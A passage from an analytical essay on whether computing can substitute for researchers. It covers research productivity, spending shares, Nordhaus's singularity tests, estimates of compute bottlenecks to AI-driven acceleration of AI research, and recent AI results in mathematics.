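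Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems explain much of the pattern, because better tools keep opening new fields where discoveries are easy. They put more weight on a bottleneck in attention. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as more are published, they rely on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Chu and Evans found that the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly as a field grows, which fits this account. If this account is right, computers that make papers easier to produce could raise output while slowing progress.

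Clancy finds a broad consensus that a constant research effort rarely produces constant percentage gains in technology. Researchers disagree about whether this means ideas are getting harder to find. Critics of Bloom and colleagues would accept constant absolute gains as steady progress. Some also object to studying one technology at a time, since the largest advances may come from new technologies, as when cars replaced horses. Bloom and colleagues' broader measures, such as years of life saved and TFP, partly answer this objection because they can capture new technologies as well as improvements to old ones. But TFP can also fall for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as a shift in consumer spending towards services.

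### What follows for the bottleneck argument

If research productivity has really fallen, counting computers as an input makes the fall larger. That leaves more for bottlenecks or harder problems to explain, but doesn't favor either explanation.

If patents are a fair count of ideas, the fall is overstated, and there is less historical evidence that research has stalled. Even so, computers cannot have been easy substitutes for researchers unless problems also became much harder. With the same 5% starting share and problems of constant difficulty, Benjamin Jones's formula implies that 35 years of cheaper calculation would raise progress per research dollar about 1.1-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.9-fold if it is 1 and 24-fold if it is 1.25. Patents per dollar actually rose about 1.5-fold, which would be consistent with computers and researchers being weak complements and problems getting no harder, or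 with a σ of 1 and problems getting slightly harder.

If most of the fall in research productivity happens after the research stage, growth figures are poor evidence about what limits laboratory research. Benjamin Jones's comparison of growth in computing and TFP would then reflect how firms adopt ideas as well as how researchers find them. Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy could still hold, since people also do some of the tasks involved in putting an idea to use. Cheap reasoning might then greatly increase the supply of ideas but raise growth only a little, unless AI also helped firms adopt them.

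To decide among these possibilities, economists would need several decades of laboratory budgets divided into people, computers and other equipment, with a separate price index for each. They would also need a measure of results that doesn't shift with patent law or citation habits. If some laboratories received more computing by chance, such as through a lottery for supercomputer time, economists could measure how much the extra computing added to their results. Records of which firms adopted each new technology, and when, would show whether good ideas now take longer to spread.

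## What spending on computers shows about substitution

Growth data reflect both how much computers added to research and how much harder its problems became. Spending on computers can help separate the two effects because it depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of computing halves while wages stay the same, a laboratory's computing bill will fall by about 30% relative to its wage bill if σ is 0.5, and double if σ is 2. If the laboratory's problems get harder, it needs more computing and more labor, but the ratio between them doesn't have to change.

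This breaks down when problems get harder in a way that calls for computing in particular, as when weather forecasters move to finer grids. Spending on computing could then rise whatever the value of σ. Otherwise the rule is simple:

spending ratio now = spending ratio at the start × λ^(σ − 1)

The spending ratio is what a laboratory, or a whole economy, spends on computing divided by what it spends on everything else. As before, λ is how many times more computing a dollar buys. Nordhaus calls comparisons of this kind "substitution tests". Computers can come to dominate an economy only if the amount of computing people buy grows faster than its relative price falls.

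### Computers' share of US income

Jones and Tonetti chart the share of US private business income that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses now have far more computing power than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected if σ is below 1.

The share fell, as it would if σ were below 1, but the fall is small for such a large change in price. A drop from 4.3% to 3.0% over 25 years implies a σ of about 0.85 if computers became 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods, which is roughly the rate Nordhaus takes from official price data. The implied σ is 0.93 if they became 20% cheaper each year, and 0.97 if their price fell as fast as the price of raw calculation. All three values are below 1 but well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use in their model.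 For the late 1990s, the same method would give a σ above 1, because the share rose while prices fell.

Nordhaus found a similar change of direction when he compared computers with other kinds of capital, such as vehicles and buildings. His elasticity for computers fell from 1.33 in 1965–1989 to 1.05 in 1989–2000 and 0.60 in 2000–2015. The elasticity for software stayed above 1 throughout and was 1.25 in the last period. Consumers also behaved differently from businesses. They spent a growing share of their money on telephones, internet services and similar products in every period he examined, although prices were falling.

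σ dropped by more than half within a few decades, which should not have happened if it were a fixed technical property of computers. Something besides price was probably changing how much people spent on them.

### How far the share should have moved

The table shows a calculation of what would have happened if price had been the only influence. It starts from the same illustrative 5% share in the early 1970s and assumes that computers did a fixed set of tasks for the next fifty years. One column uses the 100 million-fold gain in raw calculation, and the other uses the roughly 70,000-fold gain that official price indexes for whole computers would imply.

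| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Predicted share, computing 100 million times cheaper | Predicted share, computing 70,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00001% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.0005% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 14% |
| 1.25 | 84% | 46% |

The observed share of 3.0% is far from the predictions at both ends of the table. If computing were an easy substitute for other inputs, it would by now make up about half of all spending or more. If it were a strong complement and its tasks had stayed the same, its share would have fallen almost to zero. Using the official price indexes narrows the range, but the predicted share at σ = 0.5 is still about 150 times smaller than the observed one.

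The starting share is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti's chart begins only in the 1980s. If it was 1%, the predicted shares after a 100 million-fold gain are about 0.0001% at σ = 0.5 and 50% at σ = 1.25, both still far from 3%.

Taken at face value, the spending record suggests a σ just below 1. That fits poorly with the bottleneck argument, which relies on a much lower value.

### New tasks restore the share

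Economists who favour a low σ can answer that computers have taken on more tasks over time. Each time a firm hands a task to a computer, the cost of that task moves from wages to computing, and computing's share jumps. If σ is below 1, the share then shrinks as the computer gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) with showing that these two effects can balance, so that capital's share stays steady while machines improve and more tasks are automated.

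If σ is 0.5 and computers get 10% to 20% cheaper each year, the share of total costs spent on any fixed set of computer tasks falls by roughly 5% to 11% of its own level each year. Without new tasks, computing's share would halve in six to 14 years. To hold it at 4%, firms would have to move tasks worth about 0.2% to 0.4% of all costs to computers every year. Since 2000 the share has fallen by only about 1.4% of its own level each year, so on these assumptions new tasks must have offset about 70% to 90% of the loss.

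That pace is plausible because computers have taken over typing, filing, bookkeeping, booking travel and much else since the 1970s, and employers once spent a lot on wages for each of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti find another sign in growth accounts that machines have spread to more tasks. If machines had only improved at their old tasks, each unit of capital should have become more productive. But in US private business, the productivity of capital fell by 1.0% a year from 1950 to 2023, while the productivity of labour rose by 2.3% a year. They attribute the fall to firms spreading their machines over more and more tasks, which leaves less capital for each. This evidence is imperfect because official statistics already count part of the improvement in computers as a larger quantity of capital.

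Important new tasks for people could instead lower computing's share, even without any change in price. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, Nordhaus describes a race between machines that take over existing tasks and innovation that creates new ones for people, such as designing autonomous cars.

This answer preserves the bottleneck argument but makes the spending share weaker evidence for it. If new tasks kept adding to the share, the true σ must be lower than the 0.85 to 0.97 implied by price alone. How much lower depends on how fast tasks moved, which nobody has measured well. A σ of 0.3 with a rapid spread of tasks and a σ of 0.8 with a slower spread could both produce the same 3.0%.

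Forecasters therefore also need to know which new tasks computers will do, as well as how many more calculations a dollar will buy. Suppose computing takes 3% of a research budget, σ is 0.5, and computing becomes another 100 times cheaper. If computers keep the same tasks, Benjamin Jones's formula gives about 6% more progress from the same budget. If computers first take over tasks that make up another 30% of costs, and all their work then becomes 100 times cheaper, the formula gives twice as much progress.

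Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus used spending shares as part of a broader check on whether the economy was approaching what he calls a singularity, a point beyond which better information technology makes growth rise rapidly. For his tests, he set that point at 20% growth a year.

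His 2015 draft included tests of wages and of the price of capital goods. He later replaced these with a test of the elasticity of substitution and a test for errors in measuring productivity. The table gives the results from his 2017 revision, which has the same six tests as the article published in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* still follows three of the six, and the last column gives its readings for July 2026.

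| Sign of approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are substitutes (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Not followed |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about 100 years from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not followed |
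| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild evidence for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry because statisticians miss better computers | Negative | Not followed |

The result is ambiguous because it depends on what Nordhaus assumed about technical change. His estimate of σ for 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 when he assumed that technical change favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. Computers can easily create such a bias, so the higher figure deserves less confidence.

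The last test checks whether official statistics hide a productivity boom, as some people think. If statisticians had badly underestimated the improvement in computers, industries that use them, such as airlines, would seem to produce much more from the same inputs. Nordhaus looked for this in data for 1987 to 2014 and found extraordinary productivity growth only in the computer industry itself.

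Nordhaus estimated dates for the two positive results by extending slow trends. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, which is about the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. The share of information capital also rose, but only because of software and other intellectual property. Computers' own share had recently fallen.

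The economist Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, notes that four of the six predictions in the 2015 draft had the wrong sign, but adds that Nordhaus tested only one of many possible models. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data. A more basic problem is that a slow trend in spending reflects the tasks that computers have already taken over, so extending it for a century assumes that they will never take over new ones much faster.

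The Stanford researchers dropped the test of capital relative to output for a different reason. They argue that the ratio may fall when machines can do nearly everything, because each machine will produce more. They compare each series with what would have happened if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can earn their highest rating, "strong evidence". Capital's share of income seems to be such a case. They see no decisive evidence of a transformation so far.

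### What research budgets record

All these shares cover computing across the whole economy, including cash registers, office computers and airline booking systems. Laboratories may use computing differently. The ideal evidence would be computing's share of research budgets since the 1970s, but official US surveys do not collect it.

The closest data are for universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, publishes their research costs by type in *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Universities spent $106 million on software in 2010, or 0.17% of their research spending, and $249 million in 2024, or 0.21%. Over the same period, the share spent on equipment large enough for universities to record as a long-term asset fell from 3.5% to 3.1%, and the share spent on pay and benefits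 rose from 42% to 44%.

Even these small sums are hard to reconcile with a fixed set of tasks. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the 0.0005% predicted for σ = 0.5 would be about $160 million a year for all computing. American universities alone now spend more than that on research software.

However, the university figures have no separate line for computers, so they don't show whether computing's share of spending has risen or fallen. A cluster could count as equipment, rented computing as other direct costs, and a campus computing centre as overheads. Other direct costs and overheads each make up about 22% of spending. The cost of software that researchers write themselves appears under salaries.

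The survey of companies also doesn't report spending on computing separately. Businesses carried out $722 billion of research in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. NCSES breaks down the costs of about $96 billion of business research that other organisations paid for. Pay and benefits made up 51% of these costs, equipment expensed immediately 0.7%, depreciation 2.6%, and rent for buildings and equipment 1.0%. A company that rents computing from a cloud provider may report it as a purchased service.

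Accounting rules also mean that a sudden rise in computer purchases would show up only gradually in the research spending figures. According to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), a company that buys equipment or software with a useful life of more than a year includes only the yearly depreciation in its research costs.

Official data can therefore neither confirm nor rule out the assumed starting share of 5%. If computers made up only a small part of university equipment spending and little computer spending was recorded elsewhere, a share of 1% or less would be more accurate for academic research today. A single figure also means little because fields differ so much. A climate laboratory may depend on a supercomputer, while a chemistry group needs little beyond the computers in its instruments.

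### The data-centre boom

Spending on computers has risen sharply since the period that Jones and Tonetti's chart mainly covers. FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, which reproduces official US data, shows this investment rising 19% in a year, from an annual rate of $1,311 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1,562 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is several times the growth of the economy.

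Data centres for AI account for much of the increase. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* reports that investment in data centres, computers and software passed $1 trillion a year, a record of about 3.5% of GDP. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) uses a narrower measure that counts the construction of data centres, their networking equipment, and spending on computers above its earlier trend.

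The boom has been concentrated as well as large. The economist Jason Furman found that information equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025 (CRE Daily, *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025*). In February 2026 the research firm Pantheon calculated that US companies' investment in equipment would have been shrinking without AI (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026, when equipment and software added 1.16 percentage points to US growth, up from 0.8 in the previous quarter (TrendForce, 2026, *United States*).

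The decline has clearly reversed for spending on new machines. The stock of machines in use changes more slowly, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that information equipment's share of all business equipment has returned to levels last seen in the early 2000s. It is too early to say whether the decline in the income share has also reversed, because that share depends on income from the whole stock of computers, and a company can spend billions on a data centre years before customers pay enough to justify it.

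New uses explain the reversal better than cheaper calculation alone. The price of computing fell for decades while its share of business income drifted down, and AI chips also kept giving more performance per dollar. Buyers want AI chips for work that earlier computers could not do, such as writing software or answering questions in ordinary language. In the task model, adding new tasks in this way can raise computing's share even when σ is below 1. Some of the spending also pays for AI developers' own research, where computing takes up far more of the budget than it does in a university.

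However, investors could be wrong about how much of this work AI will take over. Computing's share rose by about 0.6 percentage points in the late 1990s, then fell by more than that after the boom ended. If σ is around 0.5 and today's data centres serve a fixed set of uses, their share of income should halve within roughly six to 14 years once construction slows. If the share holds steady or rises while computing keeps getting cheaper, tasks are probably still moving to machines.

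## What AI research shows about computing and researchers

Computing and the number of researchers have probably both grown faster in AI development than in any other field of research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for researchers, who think of better ways to build models, and for research compute, which is the computation used to test those ideas. If AI could do the thinking, a developer could add researchers by running more copies of a program, but adding chips and data centres would take much longer. The resulting speed-up in progress would depend on how well reasoning, by people or AI, can substitute for research compute.

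### The ceiling with a fixed stock of chips

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the main objection to a large speed-up in AI progress before arguing against it. The objection is that researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work without testing it, so they have to train models and compare them. Better researchers would waste less compute on poor experiments, but once every experiment was planned as well as possible, adding more researchers would achieve nothing. Progress would then slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find.

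The CES formula puts numbers on this. If research compute and researchers start with equal weights and compute stays fixed, the most that unlimited researchers could speed up progress is:

ceiling = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

Epoch AI had suggested using a σ of about 0.7, taken from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would limit progress to about six times its current speed. If σ is 0.83, the limit is 32 times the current speed. The table also shows the gains from finite increases in research labour.

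| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times | no limit |

The weights matter as much as σ. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives compute a weight of 0.45 but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. As the weight rises across that range, the ceiling at a σ of 0.71 falls from about 20 to 2.4.

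Davidson gives several reasons to distrust an elasticity (σ) taken from factories. In factory studies, the ratio of workers to machines typically changes about two-fold, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. These studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. With σ at 0.71, an unlimited number of ordinary researchers could achieve at most the same speed-up. Davidson also expects laboratories to reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, which would raise σ over time.

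His final estimate of σ is between 0.83 and 1. At those values, compute would hardly hold back the early stages of a speed-up but could well limit the later ones. He sees a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Effective training compute is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### Greenblatt's argument from history

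Greenblatt replies that AI research has already tested the objection. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, began the current wave of AI in 2012. He estimates that over the next 13 years the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and researchers' labour by three or perhaps four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now.

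Compute has grown 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as labour since 2012. If compute and labour mattered equally in 2012 and σ was 0.71, adding 1% to research compute should now speed up progress by only 0.01% to 0.025%, compared with 0.5% at the start. Compute's share of an efficient research budget should have fallen from half to between 1% and 2.5%. If the two instead matter equally today, extra researchers in 2012 would have achieved almost nothing, which Greenblatt also finds hard to believe.

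Developers clearly place some value on both researchers and compute. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers still ask for more compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that spending may go to serving customers, so it is only indirect evidence about research.

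The growth in quantities does not settle the matter, because compute also became far cheaper relative to researchers, which would lead laboratories to use more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. As a rough illustration, if a dollar had bought 49% more computation each year since 2012, the rate Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, the price would have fallen about 180-fold. A 10,000- to 100,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would then imply a σ of about 1.8 to 2.2, or somewhat less if researchers' pay rose too. But developers may have bought more compute because they found new uses for it, and the same objection applies to spending shares in the wider economy.

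Greenblatt also imagines an AI company with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think ten times more slowly, the best of them about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that it might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, he argues, researchers who were ten times faster and all as good as the best should speed progress up about ten-fold, since it would be odd if the returns to better thinking ran out at exactly the present level. This argument is weaker than his historical one, because a bottleneck makes losses larger than gains even if returns don't stop suddenly at today's level. With equal weights and σ at 0.71, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress about four-fold, and multiplying it by ten speeds progress up 2.4-fold.

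### Experiments close to the frontier

Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple version of the formula, and said that anyone using that version should set σ above 0.83. But he proposed a different way to count the input. Small experiments may reveal little about how a method will behave in a huge model, so what matters may be the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If such an experiment uses 1% as much compute as the largest run, then:

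number of near-frontier experiments = 100 × (total compute for experiments) / (compute in the largest training run)

The largest runs have grown at least as fast as the compute for experiments, so Davidson guesses that the number of large experiments has stayed level or fallen slightly over a decade. He thinks researchers' labour grew about 100-fold, or perhaps ten-fold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With σ at 0.71, a ten-fold rise in labour would cut its weight from 50% to about 28%. Large experiments would have become scarcer relative to researchers, but researchers would still be worth hiring. This version also explains the spending, because a developer has to buy far more compute to keep the number of large experiments constant.

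Davidson's own note contains an argument against the claim that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Over ten years, the compute used in training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

The strength of that argument depends on how far the number fell. Both cases below assume that effective labour grew ten-fold and that σ is 0.71. If the number halved, total research effort would still have risen about 1.5-fold, and progress would have had no reason to slow unless ideas got harder to find. If the number fell ten-fold, effort would have dropped by about 60%, and steady progress would be strong evidence that laboratories can learn enough from smaller experiments. Nobody has published a count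 precise enough to tell these cases apart.

Large experiments may also have become less scarce recently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter would pay for about seven such runs, or 700 experiments at 1% of their size. The very largest models may have taken more operations, since "most" allows for exceptions, as a commenter points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

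### Estimates from four laboratories

The first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They begin with a rule for how algorithms improve:

Ȧ = θ·A^φ·F(C, R)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and Ȧ is its rate of improvement. F is the CES combination of research compute C and researchers' work R. θ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for better ones. Once AI can do the research, R grows with A, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

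If σ is above 1, growth can then keep accelerating without more chips, as long as φ + λ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that finds this possible. If σ is below 1, F eventually hits a ceiling, and the acceleration can last only if φ alone exceeds 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still permits a large burst of progress before F reaches the ceiling, and society might notice little difference between a thirty-fold burst and an explosion.

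The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on a comparison of research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute.

Their two main estimates of σ were 2.58, with the input measured as raw compute, and −0.10, with it measured as near-frontier experiments. The first makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second is impossible in the model, which doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as training runs grew.

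| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true of the second column but not quite of the first, where recalculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1. With equal weights, the lower value gives a ceiling of more than 300-fold, so the practical difference between weak complements and substitutes may be small for a long time. But the drop shows how much the headline estimate depends on an uncertain price series.

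A more serious weakness is that the study has no direct record of research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is the input whose effect they want to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which is partly why that equation explains 98% of the variation. The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

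Better records of the same kind might not resolve the conflict, because compute became cheaper, training runs grew and companies hired more people in the same few years. If an analysis includes a variable that rises steadily, such as the size of training runs, that variable can absorb the effect of prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it is not obvious which version is right.

### How fast algorithms improved

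Davidson's argument that progress did not slow depends on a measure of algorithmic progress. The usual measure is how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by estimating the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best explain 1,324 scores. The leading models' ability rose steadily, by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each year. Combining this with data on training compute, Epoch AI reports that the compute needed for a given ability falls about six-fold a year.

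Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, though he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Even when the final training run uses little compute, the experiments that came before it may have used a great deal.

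The combined pace of progress has not fallen either. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, and that many measured gains come from a few changes that help more as models grow.

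An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, supports the first suspicion. They trained small models with every combination of a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below six-fold. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, easy benchmarks and only the first stage of training, so the result may not hold for the largest models. But if better data produced most of the gains, a formula with only compute and researchers leaves out an important input, and its estimate of σ could be too high or too low.

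The second suspicion is directly relevant to the case against near-frontier experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but four-fold in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that discovers the method early and then builds bigger models will measure a large gain, but much of it will have come from adding compute, and the gain would have stayed small with a fixed stock of chips.

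Davidson expects the resulting error to be modest when companies compare one year's models with the next. In another invented example, the measured gain falls from about threefold to 2.5-fold when the new method runs on the old amount of compute. But his ten-year argument can't assume a modest error, because training runs grew enormously over the decade. Progress didn't slow over that period, but part of it may have been the delayed benefit of larger runs.

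The measured pace of progress at OpenAI has been uneven. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict text from a fixed collection. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary events can explain most of the acceleration: OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with large training runs, applied two years of stored-up research at once, and used computing capacity that it previously couldn't. If so, ideas and large runs were complements, each limited by the lack of the other, and the measured pace was not the true pace of research in either period.

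### The acceleration at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI has greatly increased the supply of research labour. From August to October 2026, evaluators at METR examined the company's internal data, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

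If we knew how much AI had multiplied researchers' labour, we could read σ from the table of ceilings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead assumes a value for σ and estimates the increase in labour. She reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, since training compute also contributes to progress. Assuming σ = 1 and equal weights, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four- to nine-fold. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates perhaps ten-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

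Her estimate and the staff's reports agree well, but this is not evidence that σ is 1. With equal weights and fixed research compute, a 12-fold rise in labour would speed up algorithmic progress 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 2.6-fold if it is 0.71, 3.0-fold if it is 0.83 and 3.5-fold if it is 1, all within or close to the two- to three-fold range. Another ten-fold rise in labour would make it much easier to distinguish these values, because the total gain would be about four-fold at 0.71 and 11-fold at 1. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. This slightly supports a high σ, but even at 0.71 Anthropic would still be less than halfway to the ceiling.

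Research compute probably didn't stay fixed, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold would take about 5.3 times as much labour if compute were fixed, but only 2.5 times as much labour and compute if both grew together. On this account, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

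The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the break in the trend at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he notes that OpenAI's models had a similar two-fold acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's models may have accelerated a year later for the same reason, which he thinks is the large-scale training of reasoning models. METR had access to evidence that he did not, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers cannot tell whether it rules out his explanation.

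### An experiment that would settle the elasticity

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. If several companies published these figures for several years, the data could replace the fixed ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Comparing rich and poor developers is less promising. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But a company with little compute can train its models on the outputs of stronger ones, so its progress partly reflects other companies' experiments.

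To measure σ properly, a developer would have to vary AI labour and compute separately and at random. It could give many teams similar research problems, then assign some teams far more labour, some far more compute, some both and some neither. The changes would have to be large, because small ones have much the same effect at any σ. With compute fixed, 100 times the labour would double output at a σ of 0.5 and multiply it by ten at a σ of 1. To save money, the developer could instead cut some teams' compute to a hundredth, because in the formula σ depends on how output responds to the ratio of the two inputs.

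A further group of teams could help test whether the bottleneck is raw compute or near-frontier experiments. These teams would get the usual total compute, but with a low limit on the size of any single experiment. If their discoveries worked as well in a large model as the other teams' discoveries did, small experiments would be good enough, and a shortage of large ones could not be the bottleneck. The teams would have to avoid sharing results, and the trial would need to last long enough for them to reorganise their work around the input they had plenty of. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, though a trial with the largest models would need a developer willing to withhold compute from some of its researchers.

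## What happened when machine reasoning became cheap

Until 2026, economists had to use the history of cheap calculation to predict how cheap reasoning would affect research. AI now reasons well at low cost in several fields, so they can compare their predictions with results.

Benjamin Jones, like the critics of the bottleneck view, expected enormous gains in mathematics. The two sides disagree mainly about fields that require experiments. Results in mathematics can show whether cheap reasoning affects research the way cheap calculation did, but only results in laboratory science can show how much the remaining tasks limit progress there.

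### Famous problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and records when mathematicians or AI resolved each one. They resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The new pace is at least 68 times the earlier average. The best known of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spaced, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

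A problem collects mentions for as long as it stays open, so this ranking favours old, hard problems and may miss some that people solved quickly in earlier decades. But a separate count gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half were resolved within about 100 years. At that rate, about 21 of 100 famous problems would be resolved in 34 years, and about a third of one problem in six months. Both lists probably leave out conjectures that people proved before they became famous, but that could hardly explain a jump of this size.

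Much of the wave came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the results in *On mass-produced math*. The company's model had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000.

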